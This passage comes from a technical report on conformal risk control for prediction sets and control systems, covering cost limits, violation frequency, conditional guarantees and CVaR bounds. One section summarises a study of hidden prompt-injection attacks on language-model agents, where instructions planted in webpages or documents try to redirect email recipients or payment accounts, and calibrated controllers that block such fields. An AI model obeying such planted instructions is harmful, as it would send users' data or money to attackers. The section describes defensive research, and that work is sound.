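Violation control found fewer suitable molecules in every case. With the network, the gap shrank from 12 percent at k = 5 to 4 percent at k = 35. With the simple score, it was between 37 and 47 percent. The simple score ignores how many doubtful molecules a list already contains, so the number of false positives probably varies more between searches, and violation control needs a much stricter cutoff to keep 90 percent of searches within the limit.

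Fisch and colleagues report the average number of false positives only when they limit the average, and the share of searches with at most k false positives only when they limit violations. One of their baselines, which returns a list of the same length for every search, still gives a hint of the gap. When violations of k = 5 were limited to 10 percent of searches, every search had at most five false positives, as it must with a list of five. The baseline would have used a longer list if all six molecules in a list of six had been wrong in no more than 10 percent of searches. When the average was limited to 5 instead, it used longer lists, which had 4.59 false positives on average. More than about 10 percent of those searches must therefore have had more than five false positives, even though the average was below five.

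### How unevenly the polyp losses are spread

The conformal risk control results of Angelopoulos and colleagues can be used to estimate how much the loss varies between the polyp images. Across random splits into 1,000 calibration and 781 test images, the average test loss had a standard deviation of 0.0114.

The calibration fixes the average loss on the calibration images at just under 0.1. The test average differs from it mainly because the split is random. If the losses on single images have a standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about

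σ × √(1/1,000 + 1/781) ≈ 0.048σ.

Setting this equal to 0.0114 gives σ ≈ 0.24. The same calculation for the photographs with eighty kinds of object gives σ ≈ 0.15. Both models have an average loss of about 0.1, but the polyp losses vary much more. The standard deviation at that average can be at most 0.3, which happens when the model misses everything in a tenth of the images and nothing in the others.

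The estimate for the polyps also limits how many images can have a large loss. A mean of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.24 imply an average squared loss of about 0.067. If no image lost more than half of its polyp pixels, the average squared loss could be at most half the mean, or 0.05. So at least about 3 percent of images must lose more than half. Markov's inequality limits the share to at most 20 percent. The calculation is rough because it treats the selected λ as nearly the same in every split, and the range is too wide to be of much use to a doctor. The losses of individual images would give the exact share.

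### Robots with a cost budget

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured both the average cost and how often single runs exceeded a cost limit, using the same runs. They trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and costs. In the navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and incurs costs for entering hazardous areas or hitting objects. The standard benchmark limits the average total cost of a run to 25.

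They compared robots trained with a limit on average cost to robots trained with a penalty that applies only to the part of the cost above the budget. Some of the control systems (or policies) learned to handle a range of budgets, and others trained for one. The table gives results for a simulated car, with 1,000 runs for each of five training seeds:

| Training method | Reward | Mean cost | Runs above 25 | Mean cost of those runs |
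|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limited, range of budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average limited, one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average limited, one budget, no running total of costs | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Excess penalised, range of budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess penalised, one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

In the first row, the car's average cost stayed within the budget of 25, but more than a third of runs exceeded it, and those runs had an average cost of nearly twice the budget. These figures are close to those of an exponential distribution with the same mean, which would put 35.9 percent of runs above 25 and give those runs an average cost of 49.4. Markov's inequality would allow almost 98 percent of runs to exceed the budget.

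Moghimi and Ávila Pires state that policies trained with a limit on average cost exceeded the budget in over 30 percent of runs in all navigation tasks except the "Circle" ones. Their tables show this for 33 of the 36 combinations of task and training method, and the other three are at 28 or 29 percent. But in 23 of the 36, the mean cost was also above the limit of 25. The relevant cases are the 13 that met the limit. They exceeded the budget in 28 to 37 percent of runs, and the average cost of the runs that exceeded it was between 44 and 59.

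The Circle tasks show that violations can also be rare when the average cost is limited. One car had a mean cost of 3.9 and exceeded the budget in 3.1 percent of runs. Those runs had a mean cost of 112 and accounted for almost 90 percent of the car's total cost.

Training may make violations more common, because a system that maximises reward uses whatever freedom the limit leaves. Moghimi and Ávila Pires illustrate this with a task in which an agent can stop or collect one more unit of reward at each step, and the total should be at most 1. When later rewards are barely discounted, one of the best policies under a limit on the average is to continue with a probability of about one half each time. The total then averages 1 but exceeds 1 about a quarter of the time. An agent that keeps count can collect exactly one unit every time, but a limit on the average does not favour this policy, since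 the average is the same.

None of these policies has an RCPS guarantee. The training adjusts a penalty until the average cost is near the budget, without held-out calibration data or an upper confidence bound. The robot's actions also affect the costs it incurs later, whereas a prediction set doesn't affect the next patient. RCPS with α = 25 would usually keep the mean further below 25, which might make violations somewhat rarer. The measurements therefore show how individual costs can be distributed when the mean is within the budget, but not how often individual costs would exceed the budget under RCPS.

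The robots trained with a penalty on excess cost aren't an example of violation control either. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to limit its speed, this training led to a mean cost of 24.8, and 39.5 percent of runs went over the budget. Those runs had a mean cost of only 27.6.

### How to measure the gap

The four-legged robot and the car in the first row of the table have nearly the same mean cost (24.8 and 24.4) and similar violation frequencies (39.5 and 36.4 percent), but when they exceed the limit c, the robot does so by 2.6 on average and the car by 21.0. The mean excess combines the frequency and size of violations. It is the average over all inputs of the amount by which the cost exceeds c, counting zero for inputs within the limit. It is 0.395 × 2.6 ≈ 1.0 for the robot and 0.364 × 21.0 ≈ 7.6 for the car. A direct test of the two guarantees should report mean cost,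 violation frequency and mean excess on the same test inputs.

For prediction sets, such a test could go as follows:

1. Choose one nested family of sets and one cost proxy, and use them for every method.
2. On each calibration sample, choose four cutoffs: with RCPS, with expected-cost control, with FavMac's violation control and with the binomial rule. Together they separate the choice of what to limit from the choice of how certain to be.
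3. Apply all four cutoffs to the same test inputs, and compute the three numbers and the value of the sets for each.
4. Repeat this for many calibration samples, and report the spread as well as the average.

Results should be reported separately for each limit, because an average over limits from 5 to 50 can't show whether violation control is stricter at one end of the range and looser at the other. The test set also has to be large enough to detect the gap. With 2,000 independent inputs and a true violation frequency of 10 percent, the measured frequency has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap like the one in the robot study, but not a difference between 10 and 11 percent.

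The digits and the MIMIC records would be good places to start, because the code is public and the sets, proxies and weights already exist. Publishing the cost of every test input would also let a hospital calculate the violation frequency for its own choice of c, which may not be among the ten limits that Lin and colleagues tried.

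## Can either guarantee hold for every particular input?

Measuring violations across all patients would still not show how likely a violation is for a patient with a particular record, and neither RCPS nor FavMac limits that probability. Lin and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for a randomly drawn input and are "only marginal".

Suppose 90 percent of patients have simple records and a 2 percent chance of a cost above c, while the other 10 percent have complicated records and an 82 percent chance. Among 1,000 patients, about 18 with simple records and 82 with complicated ones will have a cost above c. The overall frequency is 10 percent, so the hospital meets its limit of ε = 0.1.

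RCPS allows the same outcome, because with a 0-or-1 loss for violations this population has an average loss R of exactly 0.1.

A guarantee for each patient would require

P( C(S, Y) > c | X = x ) ≤ ε

for every record x, except perhaps for a collection of records with zero total probability. Here the record is fixed, and only the patient's true conditions and the calibration data are random.

### Why no method can promise this usefully

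Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that a guarantee for every particular input makes prediction sets nearly useless if it must hold for every possible distribution. The proof builds on an earlier one by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. The result applies to inputs that each have zero probability, such as patient records containing a continuous measurement that no two patients share exactly.

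For ordinary coverage with a 10 percent limit on misses, the argument goes as follows. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled scans.

1. Choose a group of possible scans, E, with a total probability of one in a million. The chance that the hospital's data include even one of them is at most 0.1 percent.
2. Imagine a second population that is identical except that every patient with a scan in E has some condition y.
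3. The guarantee must hold there too, so the sets for patients in E must contain y at least 90 percent of the time.
4. The hospital can't tell the two populations apart unless its data include a scan from E. In the original population, the sets for E must therefore contain y at least 89.9 percent of the time, even if nobody in E has y.
5. Making E rarer brings this figure as close to 90 percent as one likes. The same reasoning works for any condition y and for rare groups anywhere among the possible scans.

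Every diagnosis must therefore appear in almost every patient's set with at least 90 percent probability. With 50 possible diagnoses, the sets contain at least 45 on average. When the answer is a number, the prediction interval must be infinitely long with at least 90 percent probability. Vovk notes that this 90 percent bound can't be raised, because a method that lists every possible answer 90 percent of the time and nothing otherwise satisfies the guarantee.

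The argument also applies to costs if a cost above c counts as 1 and any other cost as 0. In the second population, every patient in E can have any combination of true conditions. The cost must therefore stay within c for every combination, however improbable, in at least a fraction 1 − ε of calibration draws.

The cost of false diagnoses is highest for a patient who has none of the listed conditions, because every diagnosis in the set is then false. To keep the cost within c for every patient, the total weight of the set must be at most c. With the invented weights used earlier and c = 10, a set could contain diabetes and heart failure, which weigh 9 together. It could not contain metastatic cancer, which weighs 25, even if the model gave it a probability of 99 percent, except in the one calibration draw in ten where the guarantee allows the limit to be exceeded. The hospital could follow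 this rule without any calibration data.

A limit on each patient's average loss has similar consequences. In the brain-scan example, with α = 0.1 and a loss of 100 for omitting "stroke", the hospital could omit it from any given patient's set in at most one calibration draw in a thousand. Estimating one patient's average loss from data is also difficult. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites related impossibility results for inference about a mean or median at a particular input.

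These results depend on making no assumptions about the distribution. If each record had only an age band and a sex, many patients would share each one, and the hospital could calibrate separately for each record. Alternatively, it could assume that patients with similar records have similar risks. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that a strong form of conditional validity is then achievable as the sample grows without limit, although the results for finite samples are less satisfactory. The data can't confirm such an assumption everywhere because, as the proof shows, a rare group with very different risks may not appear in them at all.

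### Protecting every large group

A weaker guarantee would hold only for groups above a certain size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor predicting how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Intervals that are right 95 percent of the time could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. The doctor might therefore want intervals that are right 95 percent of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

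A simple way to keep misses to at most 5 percent in any group that contains a tenth of patients is to make the overall limit ten times stricter, at 0.5 percent. But 99.5 percent intervals can be much wider than 95 percent ones. Barber and colleagues prove that, when no single input has positive probability, no method can do meaningfully better without assumptions about the distribution.

Covering every group is difficult because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think to define. If each patient's record is unique, a group can be defined by listing the records of exactly those patients with unusually extreme outcomes. The intervals must cover 95 percent of these patients too, so they have to be very wide.

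The same reasoning applies to costs. Suppose the hospital wants a violation frequency of at most 10 percent in every group that contains a tenth of its patients, and its sets hardly vary between calibration draws. One such group consists of all the patients with a violation and enough others to make up a tenth of the population. At most 10 percent of this group, or 1 percent of all patients, may have violations. Because the group includes every patient with a violation, the overall violation frequency must be at most 1 percent.

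### Groups chosen in advance

The hospital can do much better if it names the groups before calibration and then applies the usual rule to each group's calibration patients separately. If patients within a group are exchangeable, then by the usual proof the next patient from that group has a violation with probability at most ε.

Vovk tested this approach with a spam filter that returns "email", "spam", both or neither. The limit on missing the right label was 5 percent. Each of eight random splits had 999 calibration messages and 1,000 test messages. With one calibration for both labels, the filter missed the right label for 3.6 percent of genuine emails and 9.1 percent of spam, on average. With a separate calibration for each label, the rates were 5.1 and 5.2 percent.

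Separate calibration helped one group and hurt the other. It could likewise raise the chance of a violation from 2 to 10 percent for patients with simple records while lowering it from 82 to 10 percent for patients with complicated records. A hospital that doesn't want to raise anyone's risk can give each group the lower of its own cutoff and the common cutoff.

The same precaution works for overlapping groups. If a patient is both over 80 and diabetic, the hospital can calibrate a cutoff for each group and use the lower one. The limit then holds for people over 80 and for diabetics, but not necessarily for people who are both. To guarantee it for them, the hospital has to make them a group of their own.

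Each group needs enough calibration patients for the rule to allow anything but the safest sets. The table gives the smallest number for which this is possible, provided that none of them has a violation:

| Limit ε in each group | FavMac's rule | Binomial rule, one group, δ = 0.1 | Binomial rule, ten groups, δ = 0.1 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 459 |

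The last column divides δ equally among the ten groups so that all ten limits hold together with 90 percent confidence. In practice, groups should be larger than these minimums. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples. For a condition that affects 2 percent of patients, getting 100 examples would require about 5,000 calibration patients.

More complicated collections of groups need more data. Barber and colleagues consider groups of patients with similar records, measuring similarity by the distance between lists of measurements. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and each record has more than 2,000 measurements, as a medical image easily does if each pixel counts as one. If the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data, protecting every group of similar patients that contains a tenth of all patients is then as hard as protecting every possible group of that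 size.

Lin and colleagues tested a method with a separate guarantee for each diagnosis. For each disease code, it uses patients without the disease to choose a probability cutoff that limits how often such patients get the code by mistake. To limit the average number of false codes, it divides the limit equally among the codes. When both methods limited this average on the full MIMIC data, its sets had an average value of 1.44, compared with 1.64 for FavMac. Its value was lower partly because the equal division makes no allowance for patients who really have a disease.

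### A rare field in a language model's tool calls

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, measured what can happen to a rare group when calibration ignores it. They studied language models that act through tool calls, which are structured commands with several fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. An attacker may hide instructions in a webpage or document that the model reads. Text from these sources may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient.

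They replayed recorded runs of six models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks with hidden attacks. Each field got a score for how much untrusted text seemed to have influenced it, and a controller allowed the field if its score was below a threshold. The loss was 1 if the controller allowed a value that an attack had changed against the user's wishes, and 0 otherwise. They repeated the calibration on 20 random splits of the runs.

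Losses are most dangerous in "target" fields, such as recipients and payment accounts, which made up about 12 percent of all fields. Even with an average loss of only 1 percent over all fields, about 8 percent of target fields would have a loss if every loss fell on a target field.

Rahman and colleagues tried four ways of combining the fields into one loss with a single threshold, and compared them with a separate threshold for each type of field. They aimed to let attacked values through in at most 1 percent of target fields. With the combined losses, the rate for the worst of the six models was 3.2 to 21.2 percent, depending on the loss. With separate thresholds, the rate was 0.0 to 0.3 percent across the models.

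The separate thresholds made the systems less useful. When the controller rejected every call with a suspicious field, the models completed 9.4 to 14.9 percent of tasks with separate thresholds and 0.4 to 43.0 percent with single thresholds. In a separate comparison averaged over the six models, replacing suspicious values with trusted ones where possible, instead of rejecting the call, raised task completion under separate thresholds from 9.9 to 25.2 percent, compared with 35.1 percent without any defence. These figures come from recorded runs, so they don't show how a model would adapt after the controller blocked a call.

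Part of the drawback comes from small calibration samples, which had between 145 and 531 target fields, depending on the model. With a 1 percent limit, the conformal risk control rule allows no losses among 145 fields and only four among 531. The comparison of thresholds is also somewhat optimistic because its scores used the attacker's text, which a real controller would not have. In another test, with a 2 percent limit and scores that don't need this text, the rate of attacked target values let through was still at most 0.3 percent.

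Passwords and other credentials were too rare to have their own 1 percent guarantee, because the rule requires at least 99 calibration fields and no split had more than 22. Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrated credentials together with targets and commands. None of the attacked credentials got through in the tests, but the guarantee covers only the combined group, so in principle the losses could again fall mainly on the rarest types of field.

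Even a guarantee for target fields alone is an average over attacked and harmless fields. In these tests, attacks affected 85 to 94 percent of target fields. If they affected only 1 percent in ordinary use, a controller could meet a 1 percent limit while letting every attack through. Rahman and colleagues propose calibrating on attacked fields alone, which limits the success rate of attacks however common they are. This still requires future attacks to resemble those in the calibration data. When attackers avoided copying their text word for word and the controller used its weakest score, recalibration kept attacked values out but made the controller block or change 84 percent of harmless fields.

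### Thresholds that depend on the input

Groups are a crude way to describe patients whose risk changes gradually, for instance with age. Instead of a separate cutoff for each group, the hospital can fit a cutoff that varies smoothly with the patient's record. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* describes a condition for coverage that some of these methods use. For violations, it becomes

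E[ h(X) × (I − ε) ] = 0,

where I is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and h is a function of the record that the user chooses. If h is always 1, the condition fixes the overall violation frequency at ε. If h is 1 for people over 80 and 0 for everyone else, it fixes the frequency among people over 80. If the condition holds both for h = 1 and for h equal to the patient's age, violations are uncorrelated with age. Requiring it for every possible h would bring back the impossible guarantee for each patient, so the user has to choose a limited collection of functions.

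That choice is hard when nobody can say in advance what makes an input difficult. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm to choose the functions from the data. It applies this method to tasks such as marking regions in images, where difficulty is hard to define through groups. The method controls the expected loss for inputs of different difficulty only approximately. Angelopoulos's stability approach also extends to several parameters at once, and he uses it to reduce bias in predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

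FavMac uses the cost proxy to adapt its sets to each patient, but its cutoff limits only how often violations occur across all patients. Suppose the proxy is the predicted chance that a set's cost exceeds c, and that these predictions are exact. Many patients' sets will have a chance well below the cutoff, because adding one more diagnosis would take them over it. The calibration can therefore raise the cutoff above ε while keeping the average chance within ε, so some patients will have a chance above ε.

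The hospital can prevent this by using the lower of FavMac's cutoff and ε. FavMac's overall guarantee still holds, and each patient's predicted chance of a violation stays below ε. But the limit for each patient is only as reliable as the model's predictions, which may be badly wrong for a patient unlike any in the training data.

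## What can be guaranteed about how bad the violations are?

Violation control limits how often costs exceed c, but not by how much, and a limit on the average lets many small costs offset a few large ones. Even both limits together can allow severe violations. Suppose the highest possible cost is 100, and one patient in ten has that cost while the others have none. The average cost is 10, and 10 percent of patients have a cost above c = 10. The hospital therefore meets a limit of α = 10 on the average and a limit of ε = 0.1 on the frequency of violations, although every violation has the highest possible cost.

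### Value at risk and CVaR

In finance, an investment's value at risk is the loss it has a stated probability of not exceeding. For a prediction system, the value at risk at level 1 − ε is the smallest v such that at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs have a cost of v or less. Violation control keeps this quantile at or below c, so limiting value at risk to c is the same as limiting the fraction of inputs whose cost exceeds c to ε.

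Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share ε of inputs. If q(p) is the cost at position p in a ranking from lowest (0) to highest (1), then

CVaR = (1/ε) × ∫ q(p) dp, with p running from 1 − ε to 1.

If a tenth of patients have a cost of 100 and the rest have none, the CVaR for the worst tenth is 100. If only 5 percent have a cost of 100, half of the worst tenth have no cost, and the CVaR is 50.

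A hospital that keeps CVaR at or below c meets both of the other limits:

1. The worst share of inputs costs at least as much on average as the whole population. The mean cost is therefore at most CVaR, and so at most c.
2. Suppose a share ε or more of inputs cost more than c. Every cost in the worst share would then exceed c, and so would their average. If CVaR is at most c, the violation frequency must therefore be below ε.

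The CVaR limit also restricts how severe violations can be. All violations lie within the worst share, so together they add at most εc to the population average. In the running example, εc is 1, so if 5 percent of patients have a violation, their average cost is at most 20. If only 1 percent do, it can be as high as 100. CVaR is still an average, so it allows severe violations if they are rare enough. The mean excess over c is at most 0.9, compared with 9 when the hospital limits only the mean and the violation frequency.

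### What the stronger limit costs

Data sets A and B show how much usefulness can be lost under a CVaR limit. Each input costs a × t at cutoff t, and the limit is again 10, this time without a correction for sampling error. In A, a fifth of the inputs have a = 4, so the worst tenth all have a = 4 and their average cost is 4t. The limit therefore allows t up to 2.5.

In B, the worst tenth of the 999 inputs is 99.9 inputs. It contains all 80 with a = 10, and the other 19.9 have a = 1. The average is (80 × 10t + 19.9 × t)/99.9 ≈ 8.21t, which allows t ≈ 1.22.

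By comparison, the lower of the cutoffs from RCPS and violation control was 2.5 for A and 3.84 for B.

| Data set and rule | Cutoff t | Mean cost | Inputs above 10 | Mean cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, either rule | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0% | 10 |
| B, safer of two cutoffs | 3.84 | 6.6 | 8% | 31.5 |
| B, CVaR limit | 1.22 | 2.1 | 8% | 10 |

The CVaR limit doesn't lower the cutoff in A, but it lowers the cutoff in B by about two thirds, which makes the sets less useful for everyone. It also reduces the loss on the worst 8 percent of inputs in B from 38.4 to 12.2 each. The real drop in the cutoff is larger than the table shows, because 3.84 already includes the RCPS safety margin and 1.22 includes none. Without that margin, the safer of the two cutoffs for B would be 5.81.

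### Taking the safer of two cutoffs

The lower of the two cutoffs keeps both guarantees, because costs never rise as the cutoff falls. If calibration fails with probability at most δ₁ for the mean and at most δ₂ for violations, the chance that this cutoff breaks either limit is at most δ₁ + δ₂, even though both calibrations use the same patients.

For cutoffs on a single scale, the sum of δ₁ and δ₂ is a looser bound than necessary. Suppose that in the population the violation limit fails at cutoffs above 2.5 and the limit on the mean fails only above 6. A final cutoff that breaks either limit must then be above 2.5. The final cutoff is the lower of the two calibrated cutoffs, so the one calibrated for violations must also be above 2.5, which happens with probability at most δ₂. If the limit on the mean is stricter instead, the same argument gives a bound of δ₁. The hospital therefore knows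 that the chance of breaking either limit is at most the larger of δ₁ and δ₂, even if it doesn't know which limit is stricter.

FavMac's violation rule has no δ, but its guarantee also holds. Using the lower cutoff does not increase the violation frequency in any calibration draw, so the average frequency over draws is still at most ε.

None of this works when one limit requires longer sets and another requires shorter ones, as with limits on missed and false diagnoses, because neither direction is safer for both. In practice, people often look at the calibration data and pick a compromise, which can invalidate the guarantee. Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, using the photographs with eighty kinds of object. They chose the threshold with the lowest sum of missed and false labels on the calibration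 photographs, then used the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound at that threshold as the limit on missed labels. With δ = 0.1, the true rate of missed labels should have exceeded the limit in at most 10 percent of calibration draws, but it did so in 14 percent, both with 300 and with 500 photographs.

A hospital can avoid this problem by fixing its limits in advance. Otherwise, it needs a bound that holds at every threshold at once. For losses between 0 and 1 that never increase as the threshold rises, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a margin of √(ln(e/δ)/(2n)) is enough. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.041, compared with 0.034 for the simple Hoeffding rule. They also offer a tighter margin based on resampling the calibration data, but it is only approximately valid for finite samples.

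### One bound for the whole distribution

A user who cares about several features of the cost distribution can bound all of it at once. Snell and colleagues do this with Quantile Risk Control, which works as follows for a fixed predictor:

1. Sort the n calibration costs.
2. For each one, compute a lower bound on the share of the population that costs no more than it does. Choose the bounds so that all n hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
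3. Construct the most expensive distribution that these bounds allow. If b₁ and b₂ are the lowest two bounds, a share b₁ of inputs has the lowest calibration cost, a share b₂ − b₁ has the second lowest, and so on. Whatever share remains at the end has the maximum possible cost.
4. Compute the mean, a quantile or the CVaR of this distribution.

If the bounds hold, the true cost at each position in the ranking is no higher than in the constructed distribution, and neither is any weighted average of the ranked costs. A single δ covers all of these measures, so the user can choose which one to report after seeing the data.

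The shape of the bounds greatly affects CVaR. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov approach subtracts the same margin from every observed share. With 999 examples and δ = 0.1, this margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the constructed distribution assigns the maximum cost of 100 to at least 3.4 percent of inputs. This adds at most 3.4 to the mean, but these inputs make up a third of the worst tenth, so the bound on CVaR is at least 34 even if every calibration cost is zero.

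Snell and colleagues instead use Berk-Jones bounds, which are tighter at the ends of the ranking, where the shares vary less between samples. They also introduce a version that ignores the lower losses and applies the whole allowance for error to the higher ones, which determine CVaR.

They tested the method on the photographs with a loss that counts both missed and false labels. This loss can rise or fall as sets grow, so they divided δ = 0.05 among 500 candidate thresholds instead of relying on monotonicity. With 500 calibration photographs, the new version's guaranteed upper bound on the CVaR for the worst tenth averaged 0.419 over 1,000 trials. The CVaR on the test photographs was 0.207. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound was 0.971, close to the maximum of 1. For the mean loss, the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound was 0.055 and the measured value was 0.048. Bounds on the worst losses are looser partly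 because only about 50 of the 500 photographs fall in the worst tenth.

The experiments also show a trade-off between the mean and the worst cases. When labelling emotions in Reddit comments, Snell and colleagues chose one threshold to give the lowest bound on the mean loss and another to give the lowest bound on CVaR. The second threshold lowered the CVaR bound from 0.700 to 0.570 but raised the bound on the mean from 0.147 to 0.241.

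### Applying RCPS to CVaR

Bounding the entire distribution is more than a user needs if CVaR is the only target. Huang and colleagues turn CVaR into an ordinary average, so that RCPS can control it. If C is the cost of a random input, then for any fixed number s,

CVaR ≤ s + (1/ε) × E[ max(C − s, 0) ].

This holds because the average cost of the worst share equals s plus the average of C − s over that share. Replacing negative values of C − s with zero and including the other inputs cannot lower the result. The best choice of s makes the two sides equal. In data set B at t = 1.22, s = 1.22 gives 10, which is the CVaR. s = 0 gives 21 and s = 10 gives 11.7, which are valid upper bounds but higher than the CVaR.

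Huang and colleagues choose s on separate data, then calculate an upper confidence bound for the right-hand side on the calibration data. The transformed loss never rises as sets grow, so the RCPS proof applies. A poor choice of s makes the sets larger than necessary but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

The method needs many examples because the factor 1/ε multiplies any error in the estimated average, by ten for the worst tenth of inputs. With the simple Hoeffding rule, a CVaR limit of 10 therefore requires at least as many examples as a limit of 1 on the mean, which is more than 11,500 for losses of up to 100. Huang and colleagues use the much tighter Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound.

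In their polyp trials, they limited the CVaR for the worst tenth to 0.2 and aimed to meet that limit with 80 percent probability. They used 200 images to choose s and 800 to calibrate. The method met the limit in 83 percent of trials. Yeh and colleagues' earlier method, which controls CVaR only on average over calibration draws, met it in 65 percent.

If the average loss over the worst tenth of images is at most 0.2, a polyp can be completely unmarked (a loss of 1) in at most 2 percent of all images, which is a fifth of that tenth. A limit of 0.1 on the mean loss over all images would allow 10 percent. But the marked area had a median size of 8.45 times the polyp, compared with 7.98 for the earlier method, so most of the area a doctor would have to search contains no polyp.

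Huang and colleagues also tested entropic risk, which gives large losses extra weight without singling out a worst share. For a loss L, it is (1/k) × ln E[e^(kL)], with k = 3 in their tests. If every image has a loss of 0.1, the entropic risk is 0.1. If a tenth of images have a loss of 1 and the rest have none, it is 0.36, while the CVaR for the worst tenth is 1. With the same limit of 0.2, the method marked an area only 2.74 times that of the polyp and met the limit in 93 percent of trials. The earlier method marked an area 1.74 times that of the polyp and met the limit in 58 percent.

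### Bounding the worst cases in the next batch

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) aim for tighter limits on CVaR and similar measures in a batch of m future inputs, such as a hospital's next 500 patients. They assume that all losses are independent, follow the same distribution and have a known maximum.

The n sorted calibration losses divide the loss scale into n + 1 bins. If there are no ties, every combination of how many of the m future losses fall in each bin is equally likely. With two calibration losses and two future losses, for example, there are three bins and six possible combinations, each with probability 1/6. For each combination, the method rounds every future loss up to the top of its bin and computes the CVaR. The upper bound is the smallest value that at least a share 1 − δ of these CVaRs don't exceed. For large samples, a computer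 draws combinations at random instead of listing them all.

The tests used 200 calibration and 500 test examples, with δ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.4 on the average loss of the worst fifth. The loss was the share of true labels or pixels missed. The table compares the method with the Berk-Jones version for CVaR from Snell and colleagues:

| Data | Trials within the limit, Berk-Jones | Trials within the limit, occupancy method | Labels per set, Berk-Jones | Labels per set, occupancy method |
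|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100% | 95.9% | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Reddit comments | 100% | 92.5% | 11.1 | 5.4 |

The new method returned sets about half as long and still met the limit in more than the required 90 percent of trials, including 93.5 percent for polyps. A method that relies on a large-sample approximation met the limit in only about 84 percent of trials on each of the three tasks.

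However, the proof by Shi and colleagues has a gap. The possible distributions of future losses among the bins are equally likely only before the calibration losses are known, but the proof treats them as equally likely afterwards too. If the calibration losses happen to be low, more future losses than usual will fall in the top bin. One example has two calibration and two future losses, all uniform between 0 and 1, with the mean as the measure and δ = 0.5. The proof requires the mean of the rounded-up losses to stay within the bound with at least 50 percent probability, but the actual probability is about 40 percent. The final guarantee may still be true, because rounding up leaves some slack, and the experiments are consistent with it. Until someone repairs the proof, the Berk-Jones bounds and the method from Huang and colleagues have firmer support.

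### Frequency and cost over time

All of these methods assume that future inputs resemble the calibration data. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for control systems, such as robots, whose surroundings may change. Its method limits both the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost. A violation here means that the system leaves its safe region, and each violation has a cost between 0 and 1.

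At each step, a model predicts how far inside the safe region the next state will be. The controller may choose only actions for which this prediction exceeds a safety margin based on past prediction errors. A number called the level determines the margin, and a lower level means a wider margin. After each step, the method updates the level:

new level = old level + γ × (ε − L),

where γ sets the speed of adjustment. L is 0 if the prediction error was within the margin and 1 + β × cost otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference, the existing method that Wu and colleagues build on, uses β = 0 and therefore reacts equally to a near miss and a disaster. With a positive β, a costly violation widens the margin more.

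The level stays within a fixed range, so the average of L must approach ε over time. Because the controller chooses only actions that look safe by the required margin, a violation can happen only when the prediction error exceeds that margin. Each violation therefore contributes 1 + β × cost to the sum of L. In the long run,

violation frequency + β × average cost ≤ ε.

The frequency is therefore at most ε, and the average cost is at most ε/β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 100, the average cost is at most 0.001.

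The proof requires bounded costs and prediction errors, but not independent or exchangeable data. It also makes the strong assumption that the controller can always find an action that satisfies the margin. Wu and colleagues argue that a fallback such as emergency braking can provide one. But with ε = 0.1, β = 100 and γ = 0.01, as in one of their tests, a single violation with a tenth of the maximum cost lowers the level from 0.1 to below zero. Just after the system has left the safe region, the controller must then find an action predicted to be safe by a margin as large as the largest possible prediction error.

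The guarantee also takes time to become useful. With these settings, the formula allows a violation frequency of up to 21 percent over the first 1,000 steps and 11 percent over the first 10,000.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems. These are results for a car that earns a better score by moving fast, from a single run of 10,000 steps per row:

| Method and limit ε | Violation frequency | Average cost | Task score × 1,000 (lower is better) |
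|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware, 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Ordinary, 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

At the same ε, the cost-aware method reduced the average cost by almost 80 percent, mostly by making violations rarer. The average cost of each violation fell only from about 0.063 to 0.052. The ordinary method with a stricter limit of 1 percent did better on all three measures. The comparison at equal ε therefore doesn't show that reacting to severity works better than setting a stricter limit.

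An RCPS user could apply the same kind of loss to prediction sets, counting each violation as 1 plus β times the amount by which its cost exceeds c. This loss never rises as the cutoff becomes safer. Keeping its average at or below ε limits the violation frequency to ε and the mean excess to ε/β, so one calibration with one δ covers both. With β = 0.1 and no correction for sampling error, the cutoff is 2.5 for data set A and about 1.25 for data set B, almost the same as under the CVaR limit.
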